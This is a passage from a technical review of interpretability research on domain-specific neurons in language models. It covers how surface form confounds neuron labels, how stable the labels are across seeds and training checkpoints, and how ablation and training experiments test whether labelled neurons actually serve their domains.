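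Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested each of seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple choice. They studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, rather than neurons. For a single relation, the combined output of the heads with the largest effect on the model's answers was almost completely different in open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. When the researchers added the output for "opposite" from multiple-choice prompts to the model's activations on another task, an opening bracket gained more than any other token in one example.

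They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. In each of the four models, none of the five heads with the largest effect were among the five most consistent. If neurons behave like these heads, selecting those that most affect the answer in one format could miss the ones that represent the subject across formats.

The last control is to compare categories only on tokens that they all contain. To see what this removes, write p(t) for the share of a category's tokens that are token t, and a(t) for how often the neuron is active on that token in that category. The neuron's activation frequency is the sum of p(t) × a(t) over all tokens. The difference between two categories then splits exactly into two parts:

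f₁ − f₂ = Σ (p₁ − p₂) × (a₁ + a₂)/2 + Σ (a₁ − a₂) × (p₁ + p₂)/2

The first part of the difference comes from how common each token is, and the second from the neuron responding differently to the same token. Suppose brackets make up 8% of code tokens and 4% of maths tokens, and a neuron is active only on brackets, 90% of the time in code and 50% in maths. Its activation frequency is .072 in code and .020 in maths. Of the .052 difference, .028 comes from code having more brackets and .024 from the neuron responding to them more often in code.

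The split needs tokens that occur in both categories, because we can't measure how a neuron responds to a token in text that never contains it. Hindi in its own script shares few tokens with English, which is why the romanization experiment had to use rewritten text.

Zhou and colleagues applied the restriction to their nine groups of text. Only 6 to 11 distinct tokens, depending on the model, appeared in every sample, but these made up 9–16% of all token positions. With 6.25% of neurons selected, the average overlap between groups rose in every model, from 24% to 48% in one of them, so differences in vocabulary had made the groups look more distinct. Overlap within groups also rose, and it still exceeded overlap between groups by 37–43 percentage points, or 74–91% of the original gap.

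This is good evidence that the domain sets aren't just lists of neurons for characteristic words. However, the restriction only holds constant the token at the neuron's own position. When a neuron responds to a comma, attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens, which still differ in vocabulary and layout. A neuron that is active on every comma in a text full of brackets would pass this test. Zhou and colleagues also compared subjects within a single format, and the gap was at least 40 points in every model and at every cutoff. The difference between multiple choice and free-form text therefore can't be the whole explanation, but finer differences in layout still could be.

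### When surface form is part of the category

Some surface differences may be part of the category rather than confounds. Keywords, brackets and indentation are part of what makes text code, and a neuron for medical text can be expected to respond to words such as "patient" and "dose". *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses characteristic words to describe neurons that seem to track the kind of text the model is reading. The tokens for one programming neuron include "int", "def" and "struct", and those for a neuron related to scientific experiments include "studies", "mice" and "statistical". A neuron that combines evidence from dozens of such words is a reasonable candidate for a domain neuron, even though each word is a surface cue.

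This defence is fair if the label is only meant to describe what kind of text activates the neuron, and if nearly all text of that kind contains the surface feature. A researcher who wants to detect code in a model's input doesn't need to know whether a neuron responds to a program's logic or to its brackets.

It is much weaker if the label is meant to describe knowledge or an ability. A medical question is still about medicine without its lettered options, and Hindi is still Hindi in Latin letters. If a neuron stops responding when only the lettered options or the script change, "multiple-choice neuron" or "Devanagari neuron" (after the script used for Hindi) would be a more accurate label.

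Whether format belongs to a category also depends on the category. *From Stories to Features* (2026) represents 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts as directions in a model's activations and measures how each direction changes with the format of the prompts. Directions for register, such as how formal a text is, changed most, while those for subject matter and emotion were stable. If this holds for neurons too, a medicine neuron should still respond to medical text when the format changes, but a neuron for casual conversation might not still respond to casual conversation.

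A developer who prunes a model for Hindi using only Devanagari prompts could delete neurons that the model needs when people type Hindi in Latin letters, as many do.

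## Random seeds and training checkpoints

Even with ideal prompts, a label describes a neuron in one set of weights. It does not show whether the same model trained from a different random seed would have the same kinds of neurons, or whether each neuron would keep its label if the model were trained for longer. These two questions need different methods, because a neuron's number identifies it only within a single run.

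The numbering of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If we swap neurons 512 and 513, along with their columns in W₁ and their rows in W₂, the block's output stays the same. We therefore shouldn't expect a given kind of neuron to have the same number in two runs that start from different random weights. Even if both runs developed equivalent maths neurons and we labelled 5% of the neurons in each, only about 5% of the neuron numbers labelled in one run would also be labelled in the other. Researchers can instead match neurons by their activations, or compare how many neurons of each kind the runs have and in which layers.

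Two checkpoints of the same run are easier to compare than two runs with different seeds. Each neuron keeps its index as further training changes its weights, so we can measure the overlap between neuron sets directly.

### Matching neurons by their activations

To match a neuron across runs, we can give both models the same text and find the neuron in the second model whose activations correlate most with it. But the highest of tens of thousands of correlations will be above zero even if the neuron has no real counterpart. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore subtract a baseline. They replace the neurons in each layer of the second model with random mixtures of those neurons, which carry much the same information but don't correspond to single neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is

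e(i) = average over the other runs of [max r(i, j) − max r(i, j*)]

where r is a correlation, j is a neuron in the other run and j* is a random mixture. If a neuron's best matches in four other runs have correlations of .80, .75, .75 and .70, and the baselines average .20, its excess correlation is .55.

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 medium models, which differed only in their random seed, on 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above .5, but acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In their reference model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

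The most common universal neurons respond to a particular word or part of a word, but some respond to subject matter, such as medical text or places in Canada. The five models were much more alike in their layer profiles than in their individual neurons. In every model, neurons that promote a specific group of tokens became more common in the second half of the network, and neurons that suppress such a group became more common near the end.

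In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the matching at three checkpoints of five GPT-2 small models. The table gives the percentage of neurons that were universal at each cutoff.

| Cutoff for excess correlation | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| .4 | 9.6% | 11.0% | 11.3% |
| .5 | 4.7% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| .6 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

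The share of universal neurons changes far more with the cutoff than with training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and over 90% in the last two layers. A neuron and its counterpart could both have changed in the same way, so this doesn't quite show that the neurons kept their function.

Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. If correct, this would mean that GPT-2 small makes nearly the same predictions without about 94% of its neurons, so the result needs checking.

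Two runs could have the same proportions of domain-specific and shared neurons even if few of their neurons are universal. For example, two models could each use 1% of their neurons for French but divide French vocabulary and grammar among those neurons differently. Individual French neurons would then correlate weakly between the models.

### No repeated partition

Nobody appears to have sorted neurons by domain in several runs of the same model, each trained from a different seed, and compared the partitions. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, which a researcher could use to check whether the share of maths neurons, their layers and their overlap with code neurons stay the same from run to run.

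Armstrong and colleagues found broadly similar shares of language- and code-selective neurons in three models, but the models came from different families and differed in much more than their seeds.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat, but it covers a single grammatical rule. It follows ten runs of Pythia-410M as they learned to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet". At each checkpoint, the researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice and looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Swapping in activations from the matching sentence with a singular subject had to move the preference at least halfway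 to the other form.

The runs developed in similar ways. Median accuracy reached 97% by step 2,000 of 143,000. The group of neurons then usually shrank, but it grew again in two runs where the training loss had spiked. In a typical run, 85% of the neurons in the smallest group were in it at every checkpoint after step 8,000. The attention heads that carried the information to the verb were less stable, and no run had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

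These results suggest that learning follows the same course across seeds. However, they are based on comparisons of accuracy, group sizes and trends rather than matched neurons, and the groups are far smaller than most domain sets.

### Carriers that keep changing

*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how labels change within a training run. Wilam applied his calibrated concept profile to OpenCoder-1.5B at 35 pretraining checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For each of 169 elements of Python, he tracked the carriers, the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. Drawing new prompts for the same checkpoint changes about 16% of a carrier set, so he measured the change between checkpoints beyond that 16%.

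The carriers did not settle for any element, although Wilam had expected them to for most. The model's performance settled early in training. For 16 of the elements, the grammar restricts what can come next at certain positions. For example, a colon must follow the opening line of a `for` loop. Wilam tracked the loss at 24 kinds of these positions. Over the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training, the loss fell at 15 of them. During the rest of training, it stayed flat at 20, rose at 4 and fell at none.

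Meanwhile, the model came to depend more on whichever neurons were carriers at the time. Removing them raised the loss more than removing random neurons did, by a median of 0.06 at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end of training.

Only 14% of the neurons that carried an element at 84 billion training tokens still carried it at 2 trillion. Random sets of neurons would share 5%, and the carriers of two different elements typically share 13%. When Wilam removed the old carriers from the final model, the loss rose by .14 more than it did when random neurons were removed, with a 95% interval of −.01 to .42. The interval includes zero, so the old carriers may have had no special importance by then.

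The carriers changed more slowly as training went on but never stopped changing. The table shows how much of a carrier set changed between two checkpoints, beyond the 16% due to the prompts.

| Stage of training | Steps between checkpoints | Change at start of stage | Change at end of stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–84 billion tokens | 1,000 | 54% | 19% |
| After 84 billion tokens | 20,000–30,000 | 40% | 30% |
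| After 84 billion tokens | 50,000–100,000 | 53% | 35% |

Neurons that left a set often came back. In 57% of about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, the neuron later returned to the same set, compared with 17% for similar neurons that had been outside it at the same moment. Half of the absences lasted no more than 10,000 steps. In 92.5% of departures, the neuron's score fell by more than its sampling noise, so most departures weren't just noise around the set's boundary. But the full set never came back together. Wilam concludes that each element has a lasting pool of neurons able to carry it, and that the carriers at any one checkpoint are a changing sample from that pool.

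The result doesn't depend on the 5% cutoff. Wilam also tried the top 1% and 2% of neurons, and all neurons with scores above one, two or three noise units. These sets ranged from 744 to 14,424 neurons, and no element's carriers settled at any of the six cutoffs.

He also added artificial examples of settling to the data to check that his method could detect them. It found over 99% of the abrupt examples and nearly all the gradual ones that began by 500 billion tokens. It found none of the gradual ones that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some carriers could have started to settle slowly near the end of training.

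The distance between checkpoints can easily distort the results of this kind of study. Under Wilam's original rule, twelve elements seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint, because the last checkpoints were compared only with close neighbours, and sets from close checkpoints always look more alike. He corrected the rule after seeing the data, so the final test isn't quite the one he had planned.

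The share of neurons that carried none of the 169 elements fell from 23% at the first checkpoint to 11% at the last. About 80% of element pairs shared fewer carriers by the last checkpoint, though the typical drop was only about 3 percentage points. Carriers also became less dependent on the exact token. The overlap between the carriers of indented and unindented `for` loops rose from 44% to 59% of the maximum that sampling noise would allow.

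Standardised scores were misleading about how strongly neurons responded. The raw response shrank during training for 148 of the 169 elements, but the standardised response grew for 144, because the neurons' ordinary spread shrank faster. For example, if a neuron's response falls from 1.0 to 0.8 while its spread falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its standardised response doubles from 2 to 4.

Wilam thinks the best explanation is that many sets of neurons can do the same job, and that randomness in training keeps moving the model between them. He can't confirm this with one run of one model on artificial Python prompts. The model's loss on ordinary text also kept falling, so learning other things may have displaced some carriers.

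### Stable rankings and unstable sets

Zhou and colleagues seem at first to have found much more stability in mixture-of-experts models. For each of eleven groups of text, they used their importance score to rank all the neurons in a layer, then correlated the rankings from neighbouring checkpoints. The median correlation during pretraining was .94 for OLMoE and .84 for OpenMoE. In post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, it was above .99 for OLMoE and a third model, Instella.

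Small changes between neighbouring checkpoints can still add up. The average correlation between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only .34 for OLMoE and .45 for OpenMoE. Even when the correlation across all neurons is high, the set of top-scoring neurons, which are the ones that get labelled, can change considerably. The table shows how many top neurons would stay in the top group at each correlation if the scores at the two checkpoints jointly followed a normal distribution.

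| Checkpoints compared | Rank correlation | Top 5% still in top 5% | Top 1% still in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, post-training | .997 | 94% | 92% |
| Neighbours, OLMoE pretraining | .94 | 73% | 65% |
| Neighbours, OpenMoE pretraining | .84 | 56% | 45% |
| First and last, OpenMoE pretraining | .45 | 22% | 11% |
| First and last, OLMoE pretraining | .34 | 16% | 7% |

The 16% in the last row is close to the 14% that Wilam measured, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The close match is partly luck, because the bell curve is a rough assumption and the two figures come from different models and scores.

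Direct measurements also show that the top-ranked neurons change a lot between checkpoints. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, scored neurons by how much they raised the probability of the right answer to prompts about 906 facts and associations. They then compared the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints. In OLMoE, the Jaccard similarity was 27% at step 70,000, 17% at step 200,000 and 44% at the end. In OLMo-7B, which has no experts, it never exceeded 10%, so at most 19% of a set survived to the next checkpoint. The gaps between checkpoints grew during training, which may explain why the similarity in OLMoE dipped before it rose.

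The type of score probably also affects how stable the rankings are. Zhou and colleagues measure the size of a neuron's whole contribution, so a neuron that contributes a lot to all text will rank high for every domain and is likely to stay there. Wilam subtracts the response to a control, which removes much of this general activity and leaves a smaller score that can change more easily.

Some of the more stable results come from selected neurons. Nandan and colleagues followed neurons with a counterpart in another run, and Yao and colleagues followed the few dozen with the most influence on one choice. These neurons may be more stable than the 7,373 that respond most to an element of Python. Wide gaps between checkpoints can't explain why Nandan and colleagues found more persistence than Wilam, since wider gaps usually leave more time for change. But wide gaps can hide neurons that leave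 a set and return before the next checkpoint.

Groups of neurons can also be more stable than their members. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ranked neurons and groups of neurons, called experts, by how well their activations predicted things such as the sense of a word. The expert rankings became stable after about 15% of training and the neuron rankings after about 75%. Zhou and colleagues likewise found higher correlations between neighbouring pretraining checkpoints for experts (.99 and .92) than for neurons.

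The separation between domains was stable during training. After 20 billion tokens of OLMoE's training, two samples from the same domain shared 71% of their top neurons, while samples from different domains shared 21%. This gap stayed at 48–52 percentage points through the rest of pretraining and post-training, even though the ranking of neurons changed greatly. In OpenMoE, the gap stayed at 30–35 points. A list of maths neurons therefore goes out of date as training continues, even though a claim about how distinct the domains are can still hold.

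The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may account for some of the remaining differences. OpenCoder's main run kept it constant, whereas many developers lower it as training proceeds. In a separate branch of the training where the learning rate fell, the carriers of all 169 elements changed more slowly. The mix of training data changed at the same time, so Wilam couldn't tell which change caused the slowdown.

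Labels from a pretrained model may no longer hold after the first stage of post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers. The median rank correlation between before and after this stage was .97 for OLMoE but only .85 for Instella. On the bell-curve assumption, about 58% of the top 5% of neurons would stay in the top 5% at a correlation of .85. Anyone who wants to edit or prune an assistant should therefore label the neurons of the assistant itself.

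## Whether removing or training the labelled neurons bears out the label

Most of the scores in earlier sections describe when a neuron responds. Someone who wants to edit or prune a model needs to know whether the model uses the neuron for the category in its label. Inferring that a model uses a neuron for maths because the neuron responds mostly to maths requires several further assumptions, and one of them can be false even if the neuron passes every test of activity.

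### From response to function

1. **The neuron responds to maths itself.** The response has to hold on new maths text, and it can't come from brackets, option letters or another surface cue.
2. **Later layers use its output.** A neuron adds a vector to the model's running total, but what it adds may never affect the answer.
3. **The effect helps.** When Huo and colleagues removed one model's driving neurons, its score on driving questions rose, so some of those neurons may have been getting in the way.
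4. **No other neurons can make up for its loss.** A neuron with a backup does serve maths, but removing it won't show this.
5. **Other categories depend on it less.** Otherwise the neuron serves maths without being specific to it.

Activity alone doesn't show whether the second and third premises hold. Suppose a neuron has activation a, and each unit of activation raises the model's score for the right answer by g. Setting the neuron to zero then lowers that score by about a × g. Neuron A averages .90 on maths, but if its g is zero, removing it has almost no effect on the score. Removing a neuron with a tenth of A's activity and a g of 5 would lower the score by about .45.

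Even a score that includes g can miss a neuron's function if another neuron duplicates it. Suppose a later layer gives the right answer whenever its input is at least 1.0, and two neurons each supply 1.2. The right answer is lost only if both neurons are removed. A small change in either neuron also has no effect, so g is zero for both.

### What to compare the damage with

The usual control is to remove a random set of neurons of the same size, but this can itself have a sizeable effect. Armstrong and colleagues removed a random 2% of neurons from each model and tested it on 150 grade-school maths problems. Accuracy fell from 37.3% to 29.3% in Llama and from 40.7% to 34.0% in Mistral, but rose from 30.7% to 36.0% in Qwen. Each change has a standard error of about 5 points because there were so few problems, and they drew only one random set per model. Several random sets would give a steadier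 baseline.

A random set of neurons of the same size may be much less active than the labelled set. On law text, zeroing changes neuron B's activation by 2.00 and neuron C's by .0004. Zeroing neurons selected for being active on Chinese will therefore disturb the model's processing of Chinese text more than zeroing random neurons. A fairer control would be neurons that are just as active on Chinese but also active on other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used a related control, moving random neurons equally far from their usual values.

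Researchers also need to measure the damage to other categories. Low damage there may add no evidence beyond the activity score, because zeroing a neuron that barely activates on English can't affect English much. It also helps to run the test in both directions. If removing maths neurons harms maths but not law, maths may be the more fragile ability, but that can't explain the results if removing law neurons also harms law but not maths.

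### Neurons chosen by their estimated effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues ran the test in both directions for 46 tasks. For each task, they took the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. While the model did a different task, they replaced those neurons' values with the ones they would have had on a similar question with a different answer. For example, while the model answered "666 / 18 =", they could give the neurons chosen for addition their values from "486 / 18 =".

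Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Source of the altered neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | .5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

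Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, so it largely determines the average of 25.9. Weighting the four domains equally gives an average of 19.1. Some of the formal tasks are also near-duplicates, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so part of the effect may reflect shared arithmetic instead of formal reasoning in general. For social reasoning, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant.

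The score used in these ablations includes a gradient, which has the same role as g above, so the score already selects for neurons that affect the answer. The results support the labels of neurons that passed this stricter selection, but they don't test labels based on activation alone.

Han and colleagues used neurons from other domains as the comparison and did not test a random set. This is a stricter control in one respect, because those neurons matter to some task. But it doesn't show how much of the 2.5 points comes from general disruption and how much from neurons that both domains use.

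### The replacement value

The effect of removing a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a neuron averages 2.3 on maths and 2.0 on code and law. Setting it to zero changes its activation by 2.3 on maths and 2.0 elsewhere, so the damage may look general. Setting it to its overall average of 2.1 changes it by only 0.2 on maths and 0.1 elsewhere. Setting it to zero tests whether the model needs the neuron's output at all, while using the average tests whether the model needs the variation in that output. Using the neuron's activation from a question with a different answer also pushes the model towards that answer.

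Han and colleagues compared all three in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the percentage-point loss of accuracy in the neurons' own domain, then in other domains.

| Domain | Value from another question | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / .6 | 6.2 / .7 |
| Language | 19.6 / .4 | 6.2 / .6 | 8.5 / .7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / .6 | 3.7 / .6 |
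| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / .6 | 1.5 / .6 |

Disrupting the labelled neurons reduces performance most in their own domain in every case, so the direction of the result is secure, but its size is not. Most of the headline loss comes from giving the model misleading values, and the loss is much smaller when the same neurons carry no information. Setting the neurons to zero does more harm than setting them to their average for language and physical reasoning, and less for the other two domains.

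The replacement value can matter even more for neurons that are normally quiet, such as the English neurons that the distribution-based method found.

The number of neurons also matters. The next table gives results for the same model, with values from another question and the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons altered | Loss, same domain | Loss, other domains | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
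| .05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| .1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

Altering more neurons lowers the ratio of same-domain to other-domain accuracy loss, but widens the gap between the two in percentage points. When 5% of neurons are altered, a task in another domain loses almost as much accuracy as a task in the same domain loses when 0.1% are altered. A 17-point loss is therefore weak evidence of specificity unless the number of neurons altered and the loss in other domains are also reported.

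### Domains that can be read but not removed

Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by activity, using their domain share. For each category, they zeroed the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for it, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing a random set.

For English, code, Spanish and Chinese, removing the labelled neurons hurt performance almost entirely on the category in the label. The average loss for that category rose by 1.82 to 3.37, depending on the model, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 6 to 29. The average change for the other categories was between −.06 and .01. In the most extreme case, removing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58 and its loss on English by .013. Removing only .5% of the neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09.

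The "code" label was too narrow. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 16–24 points more than removing random neurons did, although the problems are in ordinary English. Removing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in Llama and 2.0 in Mistral, and did not lower it in Qwen. The code neurons had looked specific because the original comparison included English, Spanish and Chinese text but no maths, so it could not show whether they were also used for maths.

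Academic subjects gave a much weaker pattern. A simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations more than 85% of the time, but removing a subject's neurons didn't produce damage confined to that subject. Information spread thinly across many neurons can be easy to read but hard to remove. Suppose 1,000 neurons each distinguish maths from law with a standardised difference of 0.1, and their noise is independent. Together they have a standardised difference of 3.16, which is enough to classify 94% of prompts correctly, and removing 2% of them would leave accuracy at about 94%.

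Removing a subject's neurons reduced accuracy by an average of .121–.181 on that subject's questions and .031–.076 on the others, so Armstrong and colleagues go too far in describing the damage as flat. These ranges imply a ratio of at least 3.9 between the two losses in one model, although they report that it never exceeded 2.4. Removing the elementary-science neurons also harmed every subject, which makes the averages harder to interpret. The evidence supports a large difference between languages and subjects, but it doesn't show that subject-specific effects are completely absent.

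This result also doesn't conflict with the separation that Han and colleagues found between kinds of reasoning. They used effect-based scores, much smaller sets and misleading replacement values. Their tasks also required different operations, whereas the academic subjects all used multiple-choice questions. Either the methods or the categories could explain the different results. Applying a gradient-based score to the academic subjects would help show which does.

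Activity can also be a poor guide to which neurons are language-specific. LAPE did well in the tests by Tang and colleagues, but Armstrong and colleagues cite later work by Le and Li (2026) in which the neurons LAPE selected scored close to zero on a measure of language-specific effects.

### Which language neurons matter for generation

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* grouped LAPE's neurons by how they responded to changes in the text. Zeroing the Hindi neurons that LAPE selected both before and after shuffling the words did far more damage than zeroing random neurons, and made the model mix scripts within words and switch language abruptly. Zeroing the equivalent English neurons did less damage. It raised perplexity by 12%, a small effect given that zeroing random sets changed perplexity by up to 6% in either direction.

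The researchers conclude that the neurons most necessary for generation are those still selected when the surface of the text changes. The shuffling results fit this conclusion, but the script results fit it less well, because neurons selected for native script alone had much larger effects than those selected for both scripts.

The switch from Hindi to English described earlier also shows how a single measure can mislead. Perplexity fell to 0.31 of its original value, which would normally mean the model had improved. In Llama-3-8B, the same kind of replacement multiplied perplexity by 7.74. Researchers therefore need to read the model's output as well as measure its perplexity.

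### Training and altering language neurons

If neurons labelled as Hindi-specific do serve Hindi, training or adjusting them might improve the model's Hindi. Mondal and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. For each of two tasks, they trained the models in English and tested them in other languages, focusing on languages where models do poorly. In XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in XQuAD, it answers a question from a passage.

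Training the selected neurons made no difference on XNLI. The table gives Llama's accuracy with neurons chosen by LAPE.

| MLP neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| English neurons | 80.2% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Target-language neurons | 80.1% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| Both | 80.1% | 74.9% | 70.0% |
| Random neurons | 80.1% | 74.8% | 69.8% |

This is a weak test of the labels. The attention layers were also trained in every condition, and they may account for nearly all of what the model learned. The training examples were in English, and Hindi neurons are rarely active on English text, so the training probably changed them very little. A neuron can also serve a language without being what limits performance in it. If a model understands the Hindi sentences but reasons badly about them, better Hindi neurons won't help.

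Mondal and colleagues also tried setting the target language's neurons to fixed values during inference, such as their average or 90th percentile on Wikipedia text. The best gain on XNLI was 0.6 points, and some settings seriously harmed performance. On XQuAD, the effect depended heavily on how they had selected the neurons. Setting Llama's Chinese neurons to their averages raised the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 61% with neurons selected by the 90th-percentile rule, but lowered it to 10% with neurons selected by LAPE. No method gave consistent gains, which is good evidence against this way of improving a model.

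The claim that zeroing language neurons does little harm to task performance is less convincing. Zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered scores by at most 1.5 points on XNLI, but by 9–33 points on XQuAD across the two models and three languages. This may be because the neurons matter more for writing an answer in a language than for choosing between three fixed labels.

Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero doesn't truly turn it off, because zeroing the neurons did little harm while setting them to their 10th percentile clearly lowered performance. But Vietnamese was the only language in which setting LAPE's neurons to the 10th percentile did more harm on XQuAD than zeroing them. Setting a neuron to a low percentile can also do harm of its own, because the value is usually negative, whereas a neuron at zero adds nothing to the block's output.

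### Repeatable selections that miss what the model needs

A selection can be highly repeatable and still fail a test of function. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) scored the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one number in its matrix's output. The rows came from both attention and MLP blocks, so many don't correspond to MLP neurons. The researchers removed the 30% of rows with the lowest scores, which should be the ones the model needs least.

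The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, with scores computed from two collections of text, WikiText-2 and C4. Two of the scores measure a row's activity, one by its average output and the other by the size of its weights multiplied by the size of its inputs. The attribution scores estimate how much each row contributed to the model's predictions by tracing those predictions back through the network. The intact model's perplexity was 10.6.

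| Score | Overlap between collections (Jaccard) | Perplexity, scored on WikiText-2 | Perplexity, scored on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | .94 | 139,874 | 264,304 |
| Weights times inputs | .99 | 360,083 | 334,291 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | .65 | 830 | 732 |
| Integrated gradients | .77 | 98 | 206 |
| Average rank of the last two | .75 | 66 | 85 |

The activity-based selections hardly changed between collections, but removing those neurons made the model's predictions worse than uniform guessing among its roughly 128,000 tokens. The attribution-based selections varied more, and removing those neurons did far less damage, although even the least damaging removal multiplied perplexity by about six.

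Some of attribution's advantage came from choosing better layers. Eswar and colleagues also removed random rows, taking as many from each layer as each attribution method had. For relevance propagation, the random rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the method's own 830, so its choice of rows within layers did not help. For integrated gradients, the random rows gave 1,301 against the method's 98, so that method did identify less important rows. A random control that ignored layers would not have shown this difference.

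The experiment concerns general text prediction and removes far more of the model than most domain studies do, so its perplexities don't carry over to domain labels. But repeatability and causal relevance could easily diverge for those labels too, so they need separate tests. A neuron that always responds to a comma will keep its score on every new sample, whether or not later layers use it. Conversely, a model with many interchangeable neurons may have several different sets that all work. For instance, Wilam's carriers kept changing during training, even as removing the current ones did more damage.
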